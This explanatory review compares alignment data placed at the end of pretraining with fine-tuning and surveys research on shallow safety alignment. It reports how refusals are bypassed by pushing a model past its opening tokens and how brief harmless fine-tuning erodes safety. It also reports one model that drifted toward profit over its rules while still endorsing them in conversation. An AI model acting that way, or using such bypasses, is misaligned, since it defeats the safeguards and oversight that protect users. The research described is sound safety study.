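# Does alignment data placed at the end of pretraining work differently from fine-tuning?

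## Two places to put alignment data, and what "deeper" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Turning one into an assistant takes several stages of training. Alignment is the part of that training that teaches the assistant to tell the truth, accept correction and refuse to help with serious harm. Developers have mostly done this late, by fine-tuning a pretrained model on example conversations. Some now also do it a step earlier, at the end of pretraining, the stage that produces the raw model. They add large numbers of synthetic articles, stories and papers, written by another model, in which AI systems behave well.

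Researchers disagree about what adding alignment data at the end of pretraining achieves. It might give the model a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave a certain way across many situations, that is deeper than fine-tuning produces. Or it might have the same effect as fine-tuning, in which case changing the model more deeply would require starting much earlier.

### A training run from start to finish

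A model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, it learns to predict each token from those before it, across trillions of tokens of general text. Each prediction error slightly changes the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network. The learning rate controls the size of these changes.

Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually lower the learning rate to zero or close to it while switching to selected data, which is called annealing. Midtraining is a looser term for a shorter stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning, in which developers add selected data to the general text. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons for lowering the learning rate and changing the data. Smaller steps reduce the noise in the updates and let the weights settle. After trillions of tokens of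 web text, one more noisy page adds little, so better pages help more.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, typically in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on prompts paired with good responses. Preference optimisation, most often direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a checker or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

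Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its makers released the data and settings for every stage. The figures below come from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and are for the version with 7 billion weights that reasons at length before answering.

| Stage | Training data | Amount | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
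| Midtraining | Selected web text, maths, code, questions and answers, instructions, reasoning traces | 100 billion tokens | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, plus more of the midtraining mix | 50 billion tokens | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴, falling to 0 |
| SFT | Prompts with responses | 45.4 billion tokens | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| DPO | Pairs of responses | 150,000 pairs | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
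| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with gradable answers | about 105,000 prompts | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The SFT figure is large because reasoning traces are long. For the Instruct version, which answers directly, SFT took only 3.4 billion tokens. In both cases, pretraining used far more tokens than everything after it. SmolLM3, another open model, has similar proportions of pretraining and post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the totals as 8 trillion tokens for pretraining and 37.5 billion for post-training.

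Training time grows with the number of tokens. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days to train, of which midtraining took a day and a half. Late placement here means putting alignment data only in the last part of base-model training. Much of its practical appeal is that a developer who dislikes the result can redo a day or two of work and keep the six weeks before it.

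### One loss, several differences

It is tempting to think of pretraining as absorbing knowledge and of fine-tuning as training behaviour, as if the two ran on different machinery. For SFT this is wrong. Late placement and SFT both minimise next-token cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\frac{\sum_t m_t \,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a text drawn from the training data $D$, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If that probability is 0.5, the token contributes 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it contributes 0.11. The factor $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for tokens that do not. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers $L$, by an amount that scales with the learning rate. SFT uses this objective, while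 DPO and reinforcement learning have their own.

So the two placements differ in $D$, $m$, the learning rate, the number of steps and what happens afterwards.

In an invented example, a developer wants an assistant that admits its mistakes. The document version might be a 900-token news feature about an AI system that noticed an error in its own report and told its operators. All 900 tokens count toward the loss. The SFT version might be a 40-token user question and a 120-token reply admitting a mistake, and usually only the reply counts. The SFT version trains the model on the behaviour in the role it will later occupy, while the news feature trains it to predict a journalist's text. For the document to affect the model's conduct, the model has to apply a description of some AI to its own behaviour when it is the AI, an effect called out-of-context learning. The loss doesn't guarantee this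 effect, so whether it occurs has to be tested.

In practice, the difference between the formats is smaller than it sounds. Ettinger and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning conversations into the Olmo 3 midtraining mix, joining the messages with blank lines and leaving out the special tokens that mark whose turn it is. When they tried keeping those tokens, the base model emitted them in its answers and its score on a maths test fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the grading software could no longer parse what it wrote. They also found that a midtraining mix with instructions and reasoning traces did better than one without them on every group of base-model tests.

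Midtraining also usually dilutes alignment data more than SFT does. SFT data consists almost entirely of conversations, while midtraining data usually contains a good deal of general text as well. Bringing back earlier data to limit forgetting is called replay. Replay changes $D$, and so changes which updates lower the loss. An update that makes the model better at stories about honest AI and worse at everything else lowers the loss when $D$ is all stories, but usually raises it when they are 1% of $D$.

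Olmo 3's pretraining ended at a learning rate of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. Midtraining then began at about seven times that and decayed to zero, and SFT started again at roughly a quarter of midtraining's opening value. A document near the start of midtraining therefore moves the weights more than an SFT example does, and the same document near the end hardly moves them, although both placements can be called "late". The decay may also affect later fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models pretrained without decay fine-tune better.

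Midtraining as a whole usually uses more data than SFT, but the alignment data within it isn't necessarily larger than an SFT dataset. The most relevant late-placement experiments use between a million and a billion tokens of alignment data.

The two placements also differ in how much training follows them, which is probably the worst confound. Documents placed at the end of pretraining are followed by all of post-training, while SFT examples are followed only by DPO and reinforcement learning, or by nothing if the experimenter stops there. A comparison at the end of the pipeline therefore gives later training more chance to weaken the documents' effect. Testing each model right after it trains on the alignment data avoids this, but recency then inflates both results. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a study that trained a model on documents about compassion towards animals, raises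 this concern about its own results, because the compassion data came last and may have been more salient for that reason.

### What "midtraining" covers

*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls midtraining "empirically valuable yet theoretically nebulous", which seems fair. It notes that the term refers to adding multilingual and long-context data in phi-3.5, a controlled shift in the data mix in Yi-Lightning, and annealing on a special mix in OLMo 2. The size of the stage also varies widely. If long-context training counts, midtraining was about 29% of SmolLM3's base-model training and 2.5% of Olmo 3's. For the largest Llama 3 model, Mo and colleagues list an annealing stage of 40 million tokens at the end of 15 trillion.

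For alignment the important ambiguity is a different one: whether the base model was finished when the documents went in.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes adding specialised data during the annealing phase of the original run. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did something similar with stories about AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. In one variant, the stories appeared only in the midtraining stage and made up 500 million of its 50 billion tokens, or 1%.

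Other studies further trained a finished base model. *OctoThinker* (2025) trains Meta's Llama base models on additional maths and reasoning data and calls this mid-training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, started from published base models with 12 billion to about 110 billion weights and mixed their alignment documents one to one with replay. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on some 340 million tokens of the Tice stories, with nothing else mixed in. Alignment text therefore makes up 1%, 50% or 100% of the data in three studies that all call this stage "midtraining".

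*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and offers a working one, an intermediate phase that keeps some general text in the mix. Continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of a base model on documents, is the limiting case with no general text. By that definition the OpenAI experiment was continued pretraining. Tu and colleagues instead define midtraining as inheriting the learning-rate dynamics of the original run, whereas continued pretraining ignores the optimiser state, the training algorithm's running record of recent updates. Researchers who download a base model usually do not get that record, so most outside work on "midtraining" would not qualify by this criterion either.

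Training a finished model on documents is hard to tell from fine-tuning. Both start from complete weights, minimise the same loss, begin a new learning-rate schedule, and run briefly on narrow data. The remaining difference is that the first uses documents and counts every token in the loss. Researchers themselves describe this kind of training in terms of fine-tuning. OpenAI writes that it will "finetune" the model on the stories, Baines and colleagues describe their midtraining as full-weight finetuning, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* calls its method "mechanically equivalent" to synthetic document finetuning. That last study used LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that freezes the original network and trains a small add-on.

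Adding alignment data during an unfinished pretraining run is more plausibly different from fine-tuning, but the distinction isn't clean, because the Tice and Olmo 3 midtraining stages also "refresh" the learning rate. The remaining difference is mostly dilution and scale. A small amount of alignment text is mixed into tens of billions of tokens of other material, all of which the model must keep predicting well.

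### Four tests of depth

"Deeper" is a metaphor, and people who use it have at least four different measurements in mind.

Retention is how much of a learned behaviour survives later training on something else, such as SFT on ordinary conversations or reinforcement learning on maths. It needs a control, because later training also changes models that never had the alignment data. If $b$ is the rate of good behaviour in the trained model and $c$ the rate in the control, a reasonable score is

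$$R = \frac{b_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{after}}}{b_{\text{before}} - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose the trained model behaves well 90% of the time before post-training and 85% after, while the control goes from 50% to 75%. The trained model has lost only 5 points, but its advantage over the control has shrunk from 40 points to 10, so $R$ is only 25%. The advantage may have shrunk mostly because post-training taught the control the same behavior. A low $R$ can mean that post-training erased the effect of the alignment data or that it made the data redundant, and we can't tell which from $R$ alone.

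Generalisation is how far the behaviour extends to situations the data never covered. OpenAI tested its models on multiple-choice questions close to the training stories, then on chat, then on tasks where the model acts as an agent. The effect weakened as the tests became less like the stories. Baines and colleagues left two of their rulebook's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, so that only the documents could have taught them.

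Resistance is whether the behaviour holds under pressure to change. It differs from retention in that the later material opposes the behaviour rather than being merely unrelated to it. The pressure can come during training, as examples that contradict what the model learned, or during use, as an argument or an incentive. Baines and colleagues tested both by adding contrary examples to the fine-tuning data and by varying how much money the model would lose by following the rules.

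Internal change means how much the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) differ, and in which layers. Much of the talk of "shallow alignment" refers to this and to how easily the training can be undone. Internal change is the hardest of the four to interpret. A longer run at a higher learning rate will generally move the weights further whatever it teaches, so a large change does not by itself mean a deep disposition. The training method also matters, because LoRA adds a correction of limited rank (128 in the animals study) to each weight matrix it adapts, which restricts in advance the kind of change an experimenter could find.

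A method can pass one test and fail another. Suppose an AI bookkeeper learned from a few thousand articles to report its own errors. It still reports them after a long course of maths training, so its retention is good. It also reports them when writing code, which no article mentioned, so its generalisation is good. But it stops when a client adds a line to its instructions saying that every reported error costs the firm a fee, so its resistance is very poor.

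Baines and colleagues saw something close to this in an experiment. When they replaced 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit over the rulebook, their model's choices swung towards profit. In conversation, it still explained and endorsed the rules about as readily as before, so it would have passed a test based on interviews.

### Three rival answers

The case for late placement as a distinct and deeper method rests on what Tice and colleagues call the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour a base model produces when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. A polite, honest reply in the post-training data is consistent with a model that cares about honesty and with one that has learned what graders like. Which of these post-training strengthens should depend partly on which was already more probable. A modest number of documents placed just before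 post-training could therefore influence all the training that follows, much as midtraining on code can prepare a model for fine-tuning on code. On this view, the documents determine how the model generalises from SFT examples, which the examples alone cannot easily do.

Some evidence supports this. After identical post-training, the Tice model trained on the stories throughout its training gave misaligned answers to 13.2% of test questions. The model trained on them only in the final 1% of base-model training gave misaligned answers to 15.2%, with about a tenth as many story tokens. However, a prior that settles ambiguous cases may matter little when the examples are unambiguous.

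The deflationary answer is that late placement is fine-tuning with different data. Both update the same weights with the same loss, and when the base model was already finished, the procedure is the same too. Documents may well teach some things better than conversations do, since they can give reasons and cover more situations, but that advantage would come from the format rather than its place in the pipeline. If so, documents inserted after SFT should work about as well as documents inserted before it, provided the text, number of tokens, learning rate and later training are the same. If they work much worse, that is evidence against the deflationary answer.

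Another view is that only early or interleaved exposure changes the base, with interleaved meaning that the data is spread thinly among general text over most or all of pretraining. On this view, a network's representations form early and become hard to change, so late data can only redirect what is already there. Liu and colleagues found a pattern of this kind with code. Models trained on code early benefited from a heavy share of it, while models that started on it late did better with a light share. Increasing the share later did not make up for missing the early period, which they call a plasticity window. Researchers who ran late-placement experiments have also left room for this view. OpenAI suggests that earlier interventions might shape priors that last through reinforcement learning better than its own did, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* presents its results as a possible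 lower bound on what mixing the data throughout pretraining would achieve.

The argument is weakest where it extends results about code to an assistant's conduct. The Liu models had at most a billion weights, and the code they learned early or late has its own vocabulary and syntax. Honesty in an assistant may not need new representations. A base model trained on the web has already seen plenty of honest and dishonest characters, so alignment training may only need to make the honest ones the default, which late data could do well. A direct test of the early-exposure view would move a fixed number of alignment tokens from late to early in training and change nothing else. The Tice comparison does not quite do this, since the model with early exposure also got ten times as much alignment data.

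The deflationary and early-exposure answers could both be true, because late placement could work like ordinary fine-tuning while only early exposure changes the base model. The answer can also depend on the test. Documents placed late might generalise better than SFT examples, but the behaviour they teach might disappear just as quickly when the model has an incentive to abandon it.

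## Why fine-tuned alignment is called shallow

If alignment data placed at the end of pretraining works the same way as fine-tuning, it should have the same weaknesses, the best known being that safety training is easy to undo. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that interventions introduced too late may be superficial and that later fine-tuning may remove them.

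"Shallow" has at least three meanings in this literature. Alignment is shallow in tokens if it changes only how a response begins, in layers if it changes only a small part of the network, and in durability if a little further training removes it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists early tokens, sparse regions of the weights and a pull back towards pretraining as separate explanations of why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety.

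### The first few tokens

The claim about tokens comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They studied two models with 7 billion weights, Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, each in a base version and a safety-trained version. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model, and fed both versions the same text. At each position $k$ in the answer they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions' predictions for the next token:

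$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and $v$ runs over every token the model could produce next. The divergence is zero when the two versions agree. Suppose the safety-trained version gives a probability of 0.99 to the word that opens a refusal and the base version gives it 0.10. If we treat all other words as one alternative, the divergence is about 2.2. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, both versions might give 0.9 to the same next word, and the divergence would be zero.

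The measured curves had roughly this shape, high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Safety training had mostly taught the models to begin a refusal. Llama-2 started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests. The base model could already continue a refusal once it was started. When Qi and colleagues began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any further training. But anything that gets a safety-trained model past its opening words without a refusal also bypasses most of its safety training, and Qi and colleagues offer this as a common explanation for several kinds of attack.

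Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training on whole refusals should have this result. Under the next-token loss, the size of the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.02, the gradient is 0.98. Later in the refusal, when the next word has a probability of 0.95, it is only 0.05. Most of the learning therefore happens at the start. Their proof assumes that $p$ gets arbitrarily close to 1. In the two Llama base models they measured, $p$ rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off, and they count values around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose. At 0.5 the gradient is still half its maximum, so their account explains why the model learns more from early tokens better than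 it explains a complete absence of learning later on.

Whether late placement has the same problem depends on the cause. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to the sequential loss used in all language-model training, so training on documents late in pretraining should have the same weakness. But then pretraining itself would teach models mainly about the openings of documents, which is hard to believe. The explanation in terms of predictable refusals seems better, and it suggests that late placement would have less of this problem. A news feature about an AI system that reports its own error has hard-to-predict words throughout, and the AI's decision may come in the eighth paragraph. This is an inference from the mechanism, since neither paper trained on such documents.

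Fine-tuning commonly produces alignment that is shallow in tokens, but later work shows that developers can avoid this by changing how they do post-training. Qi and colleagues had already increased token depth by fine-tuning Llama-2 on 256 examples in which a response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard DPO. Average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety alignment as shallow, but its own model assesses a request before deciding how to answer, and the divergence peaks near that decision.

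### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

Of the meanings of "shallow", durability matters most for late placement, because all of post-training comes after the documents. Qi and colleagues tested durability by fine-tuning the safety-trained models on three ordinary tasks with no harmful content. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully after this fine-tuning. Before it, the rates were 1.5% for Llama-2 and 1.8% for Gemma.

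| Fine-tuning task | Llama-2 | Llama-2, gradual start | Llama-2 after the 256 recovery examples | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| School maths problems | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

Most of the damage came very early. On the summarising task, the rate had reached 22.1% after ten steps. Qi and colleagues suspect the cause was a mismatch in how answers began. Llama-2 had learned to open helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the task data went straight to the answer. The mismatch produced large updates to the opening tokens, which may have disrupted the refusal openings as a side effect.

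The other columns show that raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, called warm-up, prevented most of the loss and left performance on the tasks about the same. Gemma hardly changed, although its safety training was also concentrated in the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it at a quarter of Llama-2's learning rate, which may be part of the reason. The recovery examples made alignment deeper in tokens and more durable, so depth and durability are probably connected, but warm-up made alignment nearly as durable without making it deeper. A poor score for how well late-placed documents survive post-training may likewise partly reflect how abruptly the next stage began.

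These models were from 2023 and 2024, but the fragility persists. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several families of aligned models on only 100 harmless examples. Rates of harmful answers rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%. It made little difference whether they chose the examples whose updates conflicted most with safety, those whose updates conflicted least, or a random set.

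Guo and colleagues then looked for what the harmless fine-tuning had changed inside the model. In the aligned model, a signal favouring refusal grew through the later layers until it outweighed the signal favouring compliance. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. Swapping activations between the two models showed that the final layers determined which signal prevailed. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies the model's representations of harmful content, alignment routes them to a refusal, and harmless fine-tuning disrupts that routing. This would explain why a few safety examples restore the refusals, and why starting the answer with refusal-style words halves the rate of harmful answers.

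*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a different mechanism. Updates from a harmless task may at first point away from the directions in weight space that matter for safety, but the curvature of the loss then bends the training path towards them.

### Elasticity and the size of the dataset

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect late changes to fade. The argument starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability $p$, an ideal code can store that token in $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is the token's training loss in different units, so training a model to predict a dataset is the same as training it to compress that dataset.

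Now treat the trained model as a single compressor for everything it has seen: a huge pretraining set $D_1$, a small alignment set $D_2$ and a still smaller set $D_3$ from some later fine-tuning. The model's capacity is limited. To make the total file as short as possible it should favour the largest set, because a small saving per token there outweighs a big one elsewhere. Ji and colleagues derive a relation between the compression rates $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ on the first two sets as the later data grows:

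$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \cdot \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor", so the effect on each dataset is inversely proportional to its size. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. They use the term "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to the pretraining distribution.

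Suppose pretraining used 6 trillion tokens and safety training used 6 million (50,000 replies of 120 tokens), a ratio of a million to one. Suppose a brief later fine-tuning then raises the model's loss on the pretraining data by 0.0000001 bits per token, far too little to notice. If the constant is 1, loss on the safety data rises a million times as much, by 0.1 bits per token. Over a 120-token reply that adds up to 12 bits, which makes the model about 4,000 times less likely to produce that exact reply.

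The experiments are stronger evidence than the derivation, which has some unresolved problems. The derivation assumes that every dataset follows the same heavy-tailed distribution. It also defines the normalised compression rate so that larger values are better, although the text describes smaller values as better.

Ji and colleagues tested whether models resist moving away from pretraining by saving three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning and collecting responses from each. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the loss also depends on how predictable each set of responses is.

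The experiments on reverting are stronger evidence. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the first kind started out better but deteriorated faster, before the decline levelled off. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. It also occurred when the unsafe or negative examples came first, so models revert towards their behaviour before fine-tuning, whether that was good or bad.

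Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, confirmed that misaligned training rebounds as well. They also trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to many styles. Safety from the less varied sets faded faster, even when the later training was harmless and the models started from the same safety rate. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that reversion comes disproportionately from examples where the aligned model's predictions are far from the training targets, which fits the mismatch in openings that Qi and colleagues described.

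Huang and colleagues also trained models on a behaviour for different lengths of time, reversed the training until the behaviour was back at its starting level, and then taught it again. The models with longer initial training relearned it faster, which elasticity alone does not explain. So a disposition can disappear from every behavioural test and still leave a trace in the weights. If alignment documents are placed late in pretraining, a retention score of zero wouldn't prove that they had no lasting effect.

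### What elasticity predicts for 500 million tokens placed last

Ji and colleagues did not test placing alignment data at the end of pretraining, and they say that cost kept them from checking elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment. The following is an inference from their argument.

Tice and colleagues put 500 million tokens of stories into midtraining. Pretraining used 12,000 times as many tokens (6 trillion), but the stories are still about 80 times the size of the safety set in the example above. The same later fine-tuning would raise the loss on the stories by 0.0012 bits per token instead of 0.1, making a 120-token passage only about 10% less likely instead of 4,000 times less likely. On this reading, what a model learns from late documents should last much longer than what it learns from a typical set of safety conversations, but still be far weaker than anything pretraining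 taught at full scale.

There are three reasons not to rely on that prediction. The formula assumes that the later data is much smaller than the alignment data, which often isn't true in a real pipeline. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 was trained on 3.4 billion tokens of SFT data, nearly seven times the size of the story set. The rebound experiments also count against the prediction, because models with more alignment data lost their advantage faster. Finally, a larger alignment dataset may make the model resist later changes more, but it also moves the model further from where it started.

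The most important reason is that the formula pools the datasets and has no term for their order. It gives 500 million tokens the same durability whether they come first, last or spread throughout. Elasticity therefore doesn't favour data just for coming before fine-tuning, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. *Alignment midtraining for animals*, for instance, cites Ji and colleagues for the view that behaviours learned in pretraining are far more robust than fine-tuned ones. That may be true of behaviours supported by trillions of tokens, but the animals study used only 5.12 million tokens of documents in midtraining. Size alone would favour those documents over the 0.19 million tokens in the study's conversation-based comparison, but they are still a tiny amount of data by the standards of pretraining.

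A more hopeful version of the argument relies on the experiments instead of the formula. If models rebound towards their state before fine-tuning, and they had already trained on the alignment documents by then, the rebound might pull them back towards what they learned from those documents. Experiments would have to test whether a short final stage of pretraining is enough to move the point that models return to, because elasticity doesn't settle it.

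### Where fine-tuning changes the network

The remaining meaning of "shallow" concerns layers. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 64 in the largest OLMo 2 model, and makes its prediction from the output of the last one. An old and popular view is that fine-tuning makes only a small change, in the layers near the end. This view fits with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment mostly changes a model's style and format, not the abilities it learned in pretraining. The main evidence for the hypothesis is that as few as 1,000 good examples can turn a base model into a passable assistant.

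In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Mistral models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In the largest model, a standard measure of similarity between the two versions' activations stayed above 0.98 (1 means identical structure) up to about layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 in the last layer. When they fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight model themselves, the weights in the final layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers. So fine-tuning changed the end of the network more than the middle, as the thin-coating view would suggest.

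Although fine-tuning changes the upper layers most, tuning lower or middle layers improves performance more. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned one-fifth of the layers at a time and got poor results from the top fifth. In the smallest model, tuning only the top fifth gave a score of 13.5% on school maths problems, against 19% for tuning every layer. In the 7-billion-weight model, tuning a single block of intermediate layers gave 37.5%, against 28% for tuning every layer. *DiaBlo* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama 3 with a different fine-tuning method. Tuning only the lowest quarter of the layers gave 60.7% on the same test, against 31.6% for only the highest quarter. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) also reports that weights change most in the upper layers, while changes in the middle layers correlate best with improvement.

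Some evidence points to even lower layers. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment that undid the fine-tuning a few layers at a time. Undoing it in the bottom four layers cut one model's score to 9.8, while undoing it in any other group of four left the score between 55 and 58. A small change near the input can have large effects because every later layer builds on it. For the same reason, differences between two models' activations tend to accumulate towards the output, so some of the drop that Zhao and colleagues saw in the top layers may have started in lower ones.

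None of these four studies was about safety, and none compared fine-tuning with training on documents. They therefore can't show that documents seen late in pretraining change layers that fine-tuning misses. The layer results also don't explain by themselves why fine-tuned alignment is fragile. A change spread over every layer can still be easy to reverse if a few small updates are enough to change the final prediction, and a change in a single layer can last if altering it wouldn't reduce the loss in later training.

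The finding that alignment mainly affects the first few output tokens also doesn't show that it is confined to shallow layers of the network. Ji and colleagues make a similar inference when they cite the token result to support their claim that alignment methods "do not truly penetrate the model representations", but Qi and colleagues measured output probabilities, not representations. Producing the first word of a refusal may draw on the whole network, since the model has to process the request and detect that it is harmful before "I cannot" becomes likely. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm get clearer as a harmful response continues, even though safety training has the least effect on the output at that stage. Inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn made those signs easiest to read.

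Alignment data could therefore improve a model's recognition of harmful or dishonest conduct, or strengthen the link between that recognition and what the model does. If Guo and colleagues are right, fine-tuning mostly strengthens the link, which is more fragile than the recognition. Sam and colleagues found that simple classifiers separate safe from harmful text more cleanly in models that received safety data early in pretraining, which suggests that early data can also improve recognition. Alignment documents added late in pretraining could have either effect.

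## Starting safety training at the beginning, partway or near the end of pretraining

To test whether early safety data does something late data cannot, researchers can start the same method at different points in pretraining and compare the finished models. Two groups have done this, one in 2023 with very small models and one in 2026 with larger ones. In both studies, starting later also meant using less safety data, so neither isolates the effect of timing.

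### Feedback for the whole run, half of it or the last tenth

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. They had three separate goals: less offensive text, fewer leaks of personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that follows a standard style guide. For each goal, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training data.

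They tried five ways of using the scores. Filtering drops documents with a poor average. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in badly scored sentences. Two methods borrowed from reinforcement learning give well-scored sentences more weight in the loss. Conditional training, which worked best overall, keeps all the text but puts a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence. The model then maximises

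$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

where $x^i$ is the $i$-th sentence and $c^i$ is its marker. Suppose a forum post has three polite sentences followed by an insult. The model learns to predict all four, but it also learns that insults follow the bad marker. To get clean text from the finished model, the developer starts it off with the good marker. With conditional training throughout, the average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0011, against 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

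To study timing, Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed 50% or 90% of ordinary pretraining and switched them to the feedback methods for the remaining tokens. The documents and their order stayed the same. On personal information, conditional training gave these scores (lower is better):

| Feedback used for | Tokens with feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
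| The last half | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| The last tenth | about 0.3 billion | 0.0023 |

Neither late version matched the whole-run model on any of the three goals. The whole-run models also better resisted prompts that another language model wrote to provoke bad output, at least for offensive text and personal information. On personal information, the whole-run model took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a late version reached after one.

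The late versions, which Korbak and colleagues call fine-tuning, look more like what developers now call midtraining. The model continues to train on documents, every token counts towards the loss, and the learning rate restarts, as it does in Olmo 3's midtraining. A tenth of the run is large by current standards, since Olmo 3's midtraining took less than 2% of its base-model training.

The late versions had two disadvantages besides timing. They got half or a tenth as much feedback, and they had already spent most of the run learning to imitate offensive text with no marker on it. Korbak and colleagues attribute the result to the first, writing that alignment "is closely tied to the quantity of human feedback" a model receives. They fine-tuned some of the models on language-understanding tasks, but only to check general ability, so nobody knows whether the preference for clean text would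 have survived this fine-tuning.

### What goes into safety pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to models with 1.7 billion weights and added a test of retention. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and treated it according to its score.

A Llama model rewrote each page scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the sensitive material in context, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. A web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, for instance, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.

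Maini and colleagues turned text scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, so the refusals did not all come from an AI. They also turned the dialogues into articles about the ethics of the request, and they call these articles moral education.

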